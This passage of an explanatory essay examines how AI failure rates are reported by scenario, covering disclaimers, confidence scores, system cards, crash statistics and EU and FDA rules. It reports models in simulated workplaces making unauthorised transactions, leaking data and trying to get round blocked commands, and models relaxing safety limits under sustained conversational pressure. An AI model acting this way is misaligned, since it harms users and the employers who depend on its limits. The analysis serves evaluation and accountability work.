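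*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

Suppose "the chatbot gets it wrong" has a support of 2 and "the chatbot gets it right" has a support of 98, so a user puts the chance of a wrong answer at 2%. The developer then lists three kinds of failure, each with a support of 2. Their combined support is 6, so the user's estimate rises to 6/104, or about 5.8%, although the chatbot is no worse. The developer could counteract this by printing the overall failure rate next to the list, which is a good reason to keep the average even in a report organised by scenario.

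A report that concentrates on rare failures might instead make a chatbot seem safer than it is. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples of an event can make it seem less likely, apparently because people think about those examples and forget more common ones.

Cabrera and colleagues did not ask people how often they thought the AI was wrong, so their experiment cannot show whether either effect occurs with reports of AI failures. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same overall failure rate, show only some of them a list of failures, and later ask everyone how often the AI fails. They would also need to ask about individual scenarios, because a reader who overestimates the overall rate may still underestimate the danger in an emergency.

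## General warnings and per-answer signals as alternatives

A developer that does not publish failures by scenario can still warn users that its AI makes mistakes, either with a general disclaimer on every answer or with a signal specific to each answer, such as a confidence level. Neither method requires users to identify which scenario they are in, which is often the hardest part of using a breakdown by scenario.

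### A disclaimer on every answer

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice. Most participants were male and highly educated. Each read about ten passages from a set of 24 on finance, medicine and AI, which produced 378 sets of ratings. A quarter of the passages had no disclaimer. The others had one in ordinary text at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The medical disclaimer read "This is general information, not medical advice", while the one for AI warned that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete.

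After each passage, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the information, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

| Subject | Trust | Likely to be correct | Influence of the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4.15 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Finance | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.27 |
| AI | 3.84 | 3.99 | 3.24 |

People trusted the medical passages most, and the difference in trust between topics is unlikely to be due to chance. The disclaimer's placement did not significantly affect how much people said it influenced them. The average rating was 3.23 for ordinary text at the end, 3.40 for bold text and 3.26 for a banner.

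Even for passages with no disclaimer, people rated the disclaimer's influence as moderate, with an average of 3.12. This suggests that the rating is a poor measure of what disclaimers do. Placement may not matter, or people may be unable to tell how much a disclaimer affects them.

The study was not designed to support the claim in the paper's full title that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions". Participants made no decisions, and Todkar would have had to compare their trust with and without a disclaimer to show that disclaimers caused overconfidence. The paper does not report trust by disclaimer placement or say how accurate the passages were. If they were accurate, an average trust of about 4 out of 5 may have been reasonable. The disclaimer on the AI passages also called them information "about AI systems", so some participants may not have realised they were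 meant to judge an AI's answers.

The evidence for overconfidence comes from participants' written comments. One person said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Other users may well react the same way, but a few comments aren't enough to tell whether disclaimers raise trust on average.

A more basic problem is that general disclaimers apply equally to every answer, so they don't help users of the imaginary health assistant treat chest pain differently from a cold. Users who took the warning seriously every time would stop using the assistant even for routine questions, which it handles well, and users who ignored it would get no protection in emergencies.

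### What calibrated confidence means

An AI's confidence, like a person's trust, can be well or poorly calibrated. It is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For every confidence level *c*:

P(answer is right, given confidence *c*) = *c*

If an AI gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, for example, 80 should be right. It is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

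An AI's confidence can be calibrated and still not help users spot mistakes. Suppose the health assistant shows 98% confidence on every answer and is right on 98% of all requests. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated by this definition, yet it also shows 98% in emergencies, where it is right only half the time. The definition averages over all answers with the same score, so it can hide a weak scenario just as overall accuracy can. To help users spot mistakes, confidence also has to be lower when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

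*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) measured how well the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best measure of confidence scored 0.81 on a mix of questions from eight sources. In a separate analysis of 306 transcripts of conversations and computer tasks, the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, and every measure of confidence scored about 0.5.

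Developers often correct overconfidence by adjusting an AI's scores after training, for instance by showing 70% whenever the AI reports 90%. This can make the scores match the AI's accuracy on average, but if the original scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the adjusted scores won't either. A published failure rate would still help users. In one of the three sets of transcripts, GPT-5-mini was right only 59% of the time while its confidence stayed high. A user who knew that figure would have good reason to check its verdicts on similar transcripts, whatever confidence it showed.

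### When an AI is too confident or not confident enough

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the first experiment, 126 people looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People did ten photographs for practice, answered questions about the AI, and then did 30 more. They never learned which answers were right.

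Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one described its confidence correctly, and most thought it was about right. Trust in the AI did not clearly differ between groups.

The confidence scores still affected people's decisions. People with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice more often than those whose AI had accurate average confidence, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more of its good advice. Both groups gained less from the AI's help.

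In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same tasks with extra help during the practice round. They read a statement on whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned the right answer after each photograph and, at the end of the round, saw how accurate they and the AI had been. The table compares the two experiments. The paper does not make clear which tasks the second and third measures are percentages of, so those measures are useful only for comparing groups.

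| Measure | AI's average confidence | Without extra help | With extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that confidence was wrong | 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% |
| | 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60% | 30% | 32% |
| | 70% (accurate) | 28% | 29% |
| | 80% | 41% | 32% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 60% | 83% | 80% |
| | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice | 60% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
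| | 70% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| | 80% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

With the extra help, most people recognised that the AI was overconfident and followed its wrong advice less often. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so they gained little more from the AI than people without the help. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the predictions were equally accurate. Distrust of the confidence scores seems to have spread to the answers, much as distrust of one faulty gauge spread to others.

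The wording of the statement may have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time. The AI in the experiment was overconfident by only 10 points, so anyone who took the example literally would have discounted its confidence too heavily. Because people received the statement along with two kinds of feedback, its separate effect is unknown. A developer warning users about a weak scenario could avoid this mistake by giving the measured failure rate instead of an example.

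Li and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answers without confidence scores, so their results show that inaccurate scores are worse than accurate ones, but not whether they are worse than no scores.

People may learn to correct for poor calibration if they get enough practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used only an AI's confidence to predict whether its answer was right. They improved steadily when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant it was more likely to be wrong.

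This is encouraging for tasks that people do often. But someone who uses the health assistant mostly for routine questions would learn to interpret its confidence from those questions. If its scores were accurate for colds but far too high for emergencies, this experience could make the person more willing to believe a confident wrong answer in an emergency.

### Uncertainty in a tool that people use for a week

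Most experiments on confidence last less than an hour. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed, over a two-week period, 51 American gig drivers who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. The researchers gave them a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Drivers could use it on seven days in that period, and 33 completed all seven. The uncertainty was about future earnings, which vary even if the tool works properly, so the study provides little direct evidence about wrong answers.

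All the drivers saw an estimate for each hour, but the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the tool:

- The plain version added a single estimate for the week.
- The daily version gave an estimate for each day instead.
- The range version added a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate to each figure.
- The hedged version showed the same ranges, but said what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

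Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 5 before they started and after each day's work. The researchers also recorded whether drivers kept using the tool. They counted drivers as relying on it less if they wanted to use it less the next day or missed the next day's survey. The last two columns of the table show differences from the plain version.

| Version | Trust before use | Trust during use | Chance of continued use |
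|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.34 | | |
| Daily | 3.63 | −0.08 (uncertain) | +27 points |
| Range | 4.18 | +0.36 (uncertain) | +18 points (uncertain) |
| Hedged | 3.37 | −0.39 (uncertain) | +27 points |

Before drivers had used the tool, ranges raised trust, but only without the hedged wording. Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to possible errors. By the end of the week, trust did not clearly differ between the versions. However, drivers who saw hedged ranges were more likely to keep using the tool than those who saw the plain version. Admitting uncertainty may therefore lower people's expectations without making them stop using the tool.

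Each group had only about a dozen drivers and the study made several comparisons, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance. Continued use also does not show whether drivers followed the recommended schedule. Experience mattered here too, since drivers were more likely to continue after days when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated.

In interviews with seven of the drivers, two thought the pessimistic estimates were too low and found it hard to imagine any driver earning so little. These estimates came from the 10th percentile of past earnings, so about one in ten results had been that low or lower. One of the two drivers lost trust in the tool largely for this reason, although he had seen the hedged version. Warnings about rare failures could have the same effect, because people who have never experienced a bad outcome may take an accurate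 warning about it as a sign that the tool is wrong.

### Showing the AI's two leading answers

An AI can also show its uncertainty by giving its second most likely answer along with its first. Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about, from sources including science exams, long reading passages and transcripts of suspicious behaviour. Some people answered without help, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

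The researchers divided 122 questions according to whether the model's main answer, the one it gave most often in 20 attempts, was right.

| People's accuracy | AI's main answer right (46 questions) | AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Difference | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |

Showing people two answers clearly helped them when the AI's main answer was right, but the benefit was smaller and uncertain when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that people over-relied on the AI, since they adopted one of its suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and still 61% of the time when it was wrong.

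The evidence for such a contrast is weaker than it looks from the two headline numbers. The margins of error are wide, and by a rough calculation from them, the 12-point gap between the two gains could be due to chance. People also did no worse with the AI's help when its main answer was wrong. They got few of those questions right without it, so following a bad suggestion could not lower their scores much.

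The second suggestion could be right when the first was wrong, but people tended to settle on the first and dismiss the second, even when the second was correct. The study had no group that saw only one suggestion, so it can't show whether adding a second one reduces over-reliance.

Giving two answers might still help patients who don't realise they are in an emergency, which a breakdown of failures by scenario can't do. A patient who has not realised that an asthma attack is dangerous would not look up a chatbot's failure rate in emergencies. If the chatbot recommended an appointment but gave "go to hospital now" as its second choice, the patient would at least learn that the attack might be an emergency. For this to work, the chatbot has to rate an emergency as likely enough to mention, and the patient has to take the second answer seriously.

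### How the methods compare

No experiment appears to directly compare a breakdown by scenario with a general disclaimer, confidence scores and a second answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and the highlighting of uncertain words in the same experiment, but did not test a breakdown. Rechkemmer and Yin combined overall accuracy with confidence, and Cabrera and colleagues combined overall accuracy with behaviour descriptions. These studies used different tasks and AIs, so their effect sizes can't be ranked. The table compares how the methods work in principle.

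| Method | Must the user recognise the scenario? | Does it cover errors the AI does not suspect? | Does it differ between situations? | How much attention does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | No | Yes, but it gives no clue where they are | No | Very little, and users may stop noticing it |
| Confidence with each answer | No | No | Yes, if the AI's confidence does | A little on every answer |
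| Two leading answers | No | Only if the second answer is right | Yes | A lot, because users have two answers to weigh up |
| Breakdown by scenario | Yes, unless the interface marks it | Yes, if the developer tested that scenario | Yes | Some at first, then the effort of remembering it |

Confidence scores do better in the second column, and a breakdown by scenario does better in the third. A developer measures failure rates by comparing an AI's answers with correct ones, so the rates include mistakes the AI made with complete confidence. Confidence scores can't reveal these mistakes, and the test of chatbots on psychiatric cases suggested that such mistakes may be common in emergencies.

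Some signals on individual answers do not depend on the AI's confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies, and it proposes using software to find and highlight them. Highlighting them might have helped in the Mount Sinai test, where ChatGPT Health noted a sign that the patient's breathing was failing and then discounted it. It would not help with a wrong answer whose explanation was consistent.

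A signal that appears on every answer can also lose its effect. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients and other people answered science questions with help from a simulated AI. Participants made 30 decisions and rated their trust in the AI after each. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower.

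Some participants also read counter-explanations, short reasons why the AI might be wrong. Showing these only at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. They were less helpful when they appeared every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. When the AI was overconfident, people who saw them every time did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Showing them selectively required extra attention, since participants had to rate their trust after every decision. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

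Users waste the most attention on low confidence scores when failures are rare. Suppose the health assistant shows low confidence on 25 of the 50 emergencies it gets wrong, on none that it gets right, and on 5% of the 9,900 routine questions. Users will see 520 low scores, but only about one in 20 of those scores will be for a missed emergency. People who check several low scores and find nothing seriously wrong may start to ignore them.

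Developers can publish a failure rate and also show a confidence score with each answer. In the earlier example, patients recognised 60 of 100 emergencies, so a published failure rate prevented 30 of the assistant's 50 failures. If everyone who sees a low score also seeks help elsewhere, confidence scores alone would prevent 25. Using both would prevent 40, provided that the assistant is equally likely to show low confidence whether or not the patient recognises the emergency. But if it shows low confidence only in emergencies that patients already recognise, adding the scores would prevent no further failures.

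## What developers publish and what the law requires

Users can act on failure rates by scenario only if someone measures and publishes them. Developers of language models publish some of these rates in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models). Car companies publish crash statistics. European law will soon require some developers to describe the circumstances in which their systems become less accurate. Very little of this information is written for the public.

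### From model cards to system cards

The idea behind system cards goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a short document explaining what it is for and how well it performs. They reasoned that the people who choose a model often didn't build it, and that an average score tells them little about how well it will work for their own users.

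A model card should therefore break down results by the groups of people involved, the equipment and the surroundings. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of these factors. Their example was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and separate figures for men and for older people could have obscured this.

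Burnell and colleagues, who criticised aggregate metrics in 2023, recommended that developers break down results by task features likely to affect performance and release the result for every test case.

Today's system cards contain far more than Mitchell and colleagues asked for, but they are long. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released in September 2026, has over 200 pages.

### Conversations about suicide

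Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model bases its broadest safety figure on single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model avoided helping with the harm 94.67% of the time on the API, which other companies use to build products on the model, and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions guide its behaviour.

Anthropic also ran longer tests in which another Claude model played a user who gradually steered the conversation towards harm. Fable 5.1 passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout.

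| Subject | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Single messages, claude.ai | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) | 99.98% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.67% | 90% (± 5) | 100% | 88% (± 6) |

The model did better on single messages about suicide than it did on average across all 16 areas, so a breakdown by subject alone would have made handling suicide look like one of its strengths. The weakness appears only when the results are also split by conversation length.

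Part of the drop is expected, because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. But if each reply failed independently at the single-message rate of 0.7%, a conversation would need about 73 replies before its chance of passing fell to 60%. It seems more likely that the model becomes less reliable under sustained pressure. Anthropic's reviewers saw something similar in other areas, where the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

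The average can also be a poor guide to which model is safest in these conversations. The table compares five Claude models on the API.

| Model | Single messages, all 16 areas | Conversations about suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 54% (± 14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 58% (± 14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 63% (± 10) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 69% (± 9) |
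| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 60% (± 14) |

Among the first four models, those with higher averages score lower on conversations about suicide. The margins of error overlap, so the reversed order could be due to chance, but nobody could use the average to choose the safest model for a mental health app.

These figures omit three things, the first of which is the number of conversations. If the margin for Fable 5.1 is an ordinary 95% interval, it was based on only about 50 conversations.

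The second is severity. A conversation about suicide can count as a failure even if the model did not encourage suicide. For example, Anthropic mentions replies that acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief but discouraged it and directed the user to human support. Readers cannot tell how many of the failures were this mild.

The figures also don't show how common such conversations are in real use, so nobody can use them to estimate how many people receive a bad reply. Readers can't use them to rank the subjects either, because Anthropic graded each subject by different criteria and warns against comparing them.

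According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic has argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. This suggests that the company regards conversation length as a general problem for safety testing.

A person in distress is unlikely to see any of this. Claude's chat window shows at most a general notice that it can make mistakes. Someone using another company's app may not know that it runs on Claude, let alone whether its instructions resemble those on claude.ai. Even if they knew, neither 60% nor 94% would quite apply to them, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

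Independent reviewers make system cards easier to digest. The blogger thezvi works through the cards for newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But these reviews are also long and aimed at people who follow AI closely.

### Unwanted actions at work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and counted how often it did something it should not have. The table gives results for this model and an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, under OpenAI's default instructions, which tell the model when to ask for the user's approval.

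| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 7.4% | 4.3% | 42% |
| Data leak | 8.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 8.4% | 1.4% | 83% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% | None |

The overall rate fell by almost two-thirds, but the rate of unauthorised transactions fell by less than half, so the improvement is smaller for a company that wants the model to handle purchases.

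The effect of the approval instructions also depends on the type of action. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate was 18.8%, but its rate for unauthorised transactions was 38.0%, which the instructions cut to 7.4%. For Astra, the instructions lowered the overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0% but did not reduce data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. An employer who knew only the overall figures might assume that the instructions protected confidential data.

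The table in the card does not give the number of tasks of each type, so readers cannot work out how much each type contributes to the average. It also treats every transaction alike, whether the model spent $5 or $5,000. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the rates are not estimates of how often such things happen at work.

Developers can measure how common a problem is in real use. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguished tests on conversations close to a "worst case" from online measurements of how often problems occur among actual users. Publishing both for the same scenarios would supply the failure rate and the share of use, two of the three quantities needed to calculate expected harm.

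The health results in OpenAI's card for Astra include no score specifically for medical emergencies. The four scores are from versions of HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. HealthBench has a category for emergency referrals, so OpenAI could have reported a score for it. That score would be one of the most useful figures in the card, because independent researchers found that ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies in their main test.

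### Miles between crashes

Car companies have a simpler measure of failure, but it raises the same problem. For the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and one for every 963,000 miles driven in Teslas without it. Tesla gave the US average as one crash for every 702,000 miles.

Autopilot's apparent safety advantage in these figures, about sevenfold, may be partly due to where people use it. They use it mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile because nobody is crossing the road or turning left in front of traffic. The following figures are invented to show how much the mix of roads can matter.

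| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million highway miles | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Crashes per million miles on other roads | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Share of miles on highways | 30% | 90% |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 1.55 | 0.78 |
| Miles per crash overall | 645,000 | 1,282,000 |

In this example, cars with assistance crash 20% more often on both types of road, but overall they travel about twice as far between crashes. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It shows that Tesla's averages cannot establish whether Autopilot is safe, though it does not prove that Autopilot is dangerous. Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023), and much of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

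Crash rates also depend on what a company counts as a crash. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. The US road safety regulator noted in 2024 that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. A company that counted only its airbag crashes and compared them with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look much safer than they were.

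Tesla has since published collision figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It reports major and minor collisions separately and gives separate figures for roads other than highways. This is a step towards reporting by scenario, and drivers can use the figures by road type because they know what kind of road they are on before they switch the system on.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, goes further by comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers for 11 types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, compares the two on surface streets in the same cities and adjusts for where in each city Waymo's cars drove. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury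 crashes between vehicles at intersections.

A cyclist learns more from these results than from Waymo's overall figure of 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The method also removes much of the distortion caused by different roads. However, human drivers report their crashes less completely than Waymo does, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Waymo publishes data that outsiders can download and check, which is important when a company evaluates its own product.

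Even 56.7 million miles is too few to say much about deaths. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet no safer than the average driver would average about 0.7 deaths over this distance and have a roughly even chance of recording none.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring reports by scenario for systems it classes as high-risk, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. Under Article 13, the company that provides such a system must supply instructions for use. Among other things, these must cover:

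- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on.

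Article 13 does not require a failure rate for each circumstance. A provider could apparently comply by giving an overall accuracy figure and adding that the system may be less accurate for asthma patients who can still speak normally. That would be better than an average alone, but a hospital would not know whether the system missed 5% of these patients or 90%. The Act does require providers to record accuracy for specific groups in their technical documentation, but they prepare this documentation for regulators rather than the public.

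Providers must give the instructions to "deployers", the people and organisations that use a system under their own authority. The Act excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes from this definition. A hospital that buys a triage system is therefore entitled to the instructions, but a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home is not. Deployers of many high-risk systems must tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them, but they don't have to say how accurate it is.

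A general chatbot may not count as a high-risk triage system, because the classification depends largely on the use its provider intends. Anthropic, for instance, states that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition". Separate rules for general-purpose models require developers to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, but not to the public.

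Article 13 has not yet taken effect for these systems. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly beforehand through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will now apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

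### What the US regulator recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers report how well a device performs for subgroups of patients, such as those defined by demographics, disease severity or the equipment used to examine them. The draft recommends including this information in the device's labelling and gives an example of a model card.

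A breakdown by severity could reveal that a device does well on average but badly on the sickest patients, which a breakdown by age, sex and race could miss. FDA guidance finalised in 2017 recommends that manufacturers analyse and report clinical results by age, race and ethnicity.

FDA guidance recommends practices but does not legally require them, and draft guidance carries even less weight. As with the European rules, whether it applies depends on the product's intended use, so it does little for people who ask medical questions to a chatbot that its developer does not sell as a medical device.

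### How many tests are enough

If regulators did require a failure rate for each scenario, developers would often have too few cases to measure it well. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on *n* independent emergencies and it handles them all correctly. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of this result is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The usual upper bound on *f* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean result less likely than that. Solving for *f* gives:

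upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests, all passed | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 16 | 17.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger samples, the bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*. A developer who reports "no failures in ten emergency tests" has not ruled out that the chatbot fails one emergency in four. The developer would need about 300 tests without a failure to lower the bound to 1%, and more if the chatbot failed even one.

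This affects how to read the zeros in OpenAI's table. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round restrictions in 0.2% of tests, a rate that is possible only with more than 400 tests. If Astra was given the same number, its true rate could still be about 0.7%, even though its measured rate was 0.0%. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its tests of restrictions does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

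The formula assumes that tests are independent, but developers often run the same case several times. Anthropic, for example, tested influence operations with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. If all ten conversations in a scenario tended to succeed or fail together, 160 conversations without a failure would provide little more evidence than 16, and the bound would be closer to 17% than 2%. The same caution applies to ChatGPT Health's perfect record on strokes and other textbook emergencies, since its 128 responses covered only four conditions.

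Small samples can produce false alarms as well as false reassurance. Suppose a developer tests 50 scenarios 50 times each, and the chatbot has a true failure rate of 2% in all of them. On average, about 18 scenarios will show no failures, and about four will show a failure rate of 6% or more. A reader would see strengths and weaknesses that don't exist, and might avoid using the chatbot for questions it handles as well as the others.

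Mitchell and colleagues suggested that model cards should say how uncertain their results are. A breakdown could do this by printing the number of tests and the highest plausible failure rate beside each result. An entry such as "0 failures in 10 tests, so the rate could be up to 26%" takes up little space and is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "0 failures" alone.

### Choosing the categories

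A developer can also make a system look better by how it groups the tests, most simply by merging a weak scenario with stronger ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists results for an October 2025 version of GPT-5 by type of request. Across 12 of the types, the share of safe responses averages about 88%, but it ranges from 71% for threatening harassment to 98% for emotional reliance. If OpenAI had published only the average, nobody outside the company could have found the 71% figure.

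Verbal summaries can do the same thing. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic calls the model's performance on its standard safety tests "broadly comparable" to an earlier model's. It then says that the model improved in long conversations about biological weapons and got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would miss both changes.

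Splitting a weak scenario into very small groups can hide it too. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of questions overall but on 6 of 30 questions about asthma. If asthma questions were no harder than the rest, six or more failures would happen by chance only about once in 40,000 times, so the result is strong evidence that the chatbot does worse on asthma. The developer then divides the 30 questions into six groups of five, by the patient's age and sex, and each group has one failure. A group of five would have at least one failure about 10% of the time by chance, so the developer could truthfully report that no group was significantly worse than average.

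Developers can also choose easier cases without changing the name of a category. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for using hard cases in many of their tests, since these make their models look worse. But readers may compare one company's results on hard cases with another's on easy ones and conclude that the company with the harder tests has the worse product.

Tests also change from one card to the next, often for good reasons. Anthropic replaced its old test of influence operations with one that covers subtler behaviour. When OpenAI updated a test of whether models try to get round a blocked command, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on a mental health benchmark that the Astra card, published a month earlier, lacked. These changes make it difficult to tell whether a system has become safer in a given scenario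 unless the developer runs both versions of a test on both models, as OpenAI did for some of its tests.

Regulators could make it harder for developers to choose flattering categories by requiring them to fix their categories before testing, or by setting some of the categories themselves. But a developer might then concentrate on the scenarios it has to report and neglect others. If developers released the result for every case, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, outsiders could regroup the results and find weaknesses that the official categories miss.

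Releasing every test case is not always sensible, because some contain private conversations or dangerous requests, and developers could train future models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. An independent body could instead hold the cases privately and calculate failure rates for the types of cases that doctors or patients asked about. For example, it could calculate a rate for asthma even if the developer had reported only one for "emergencies".
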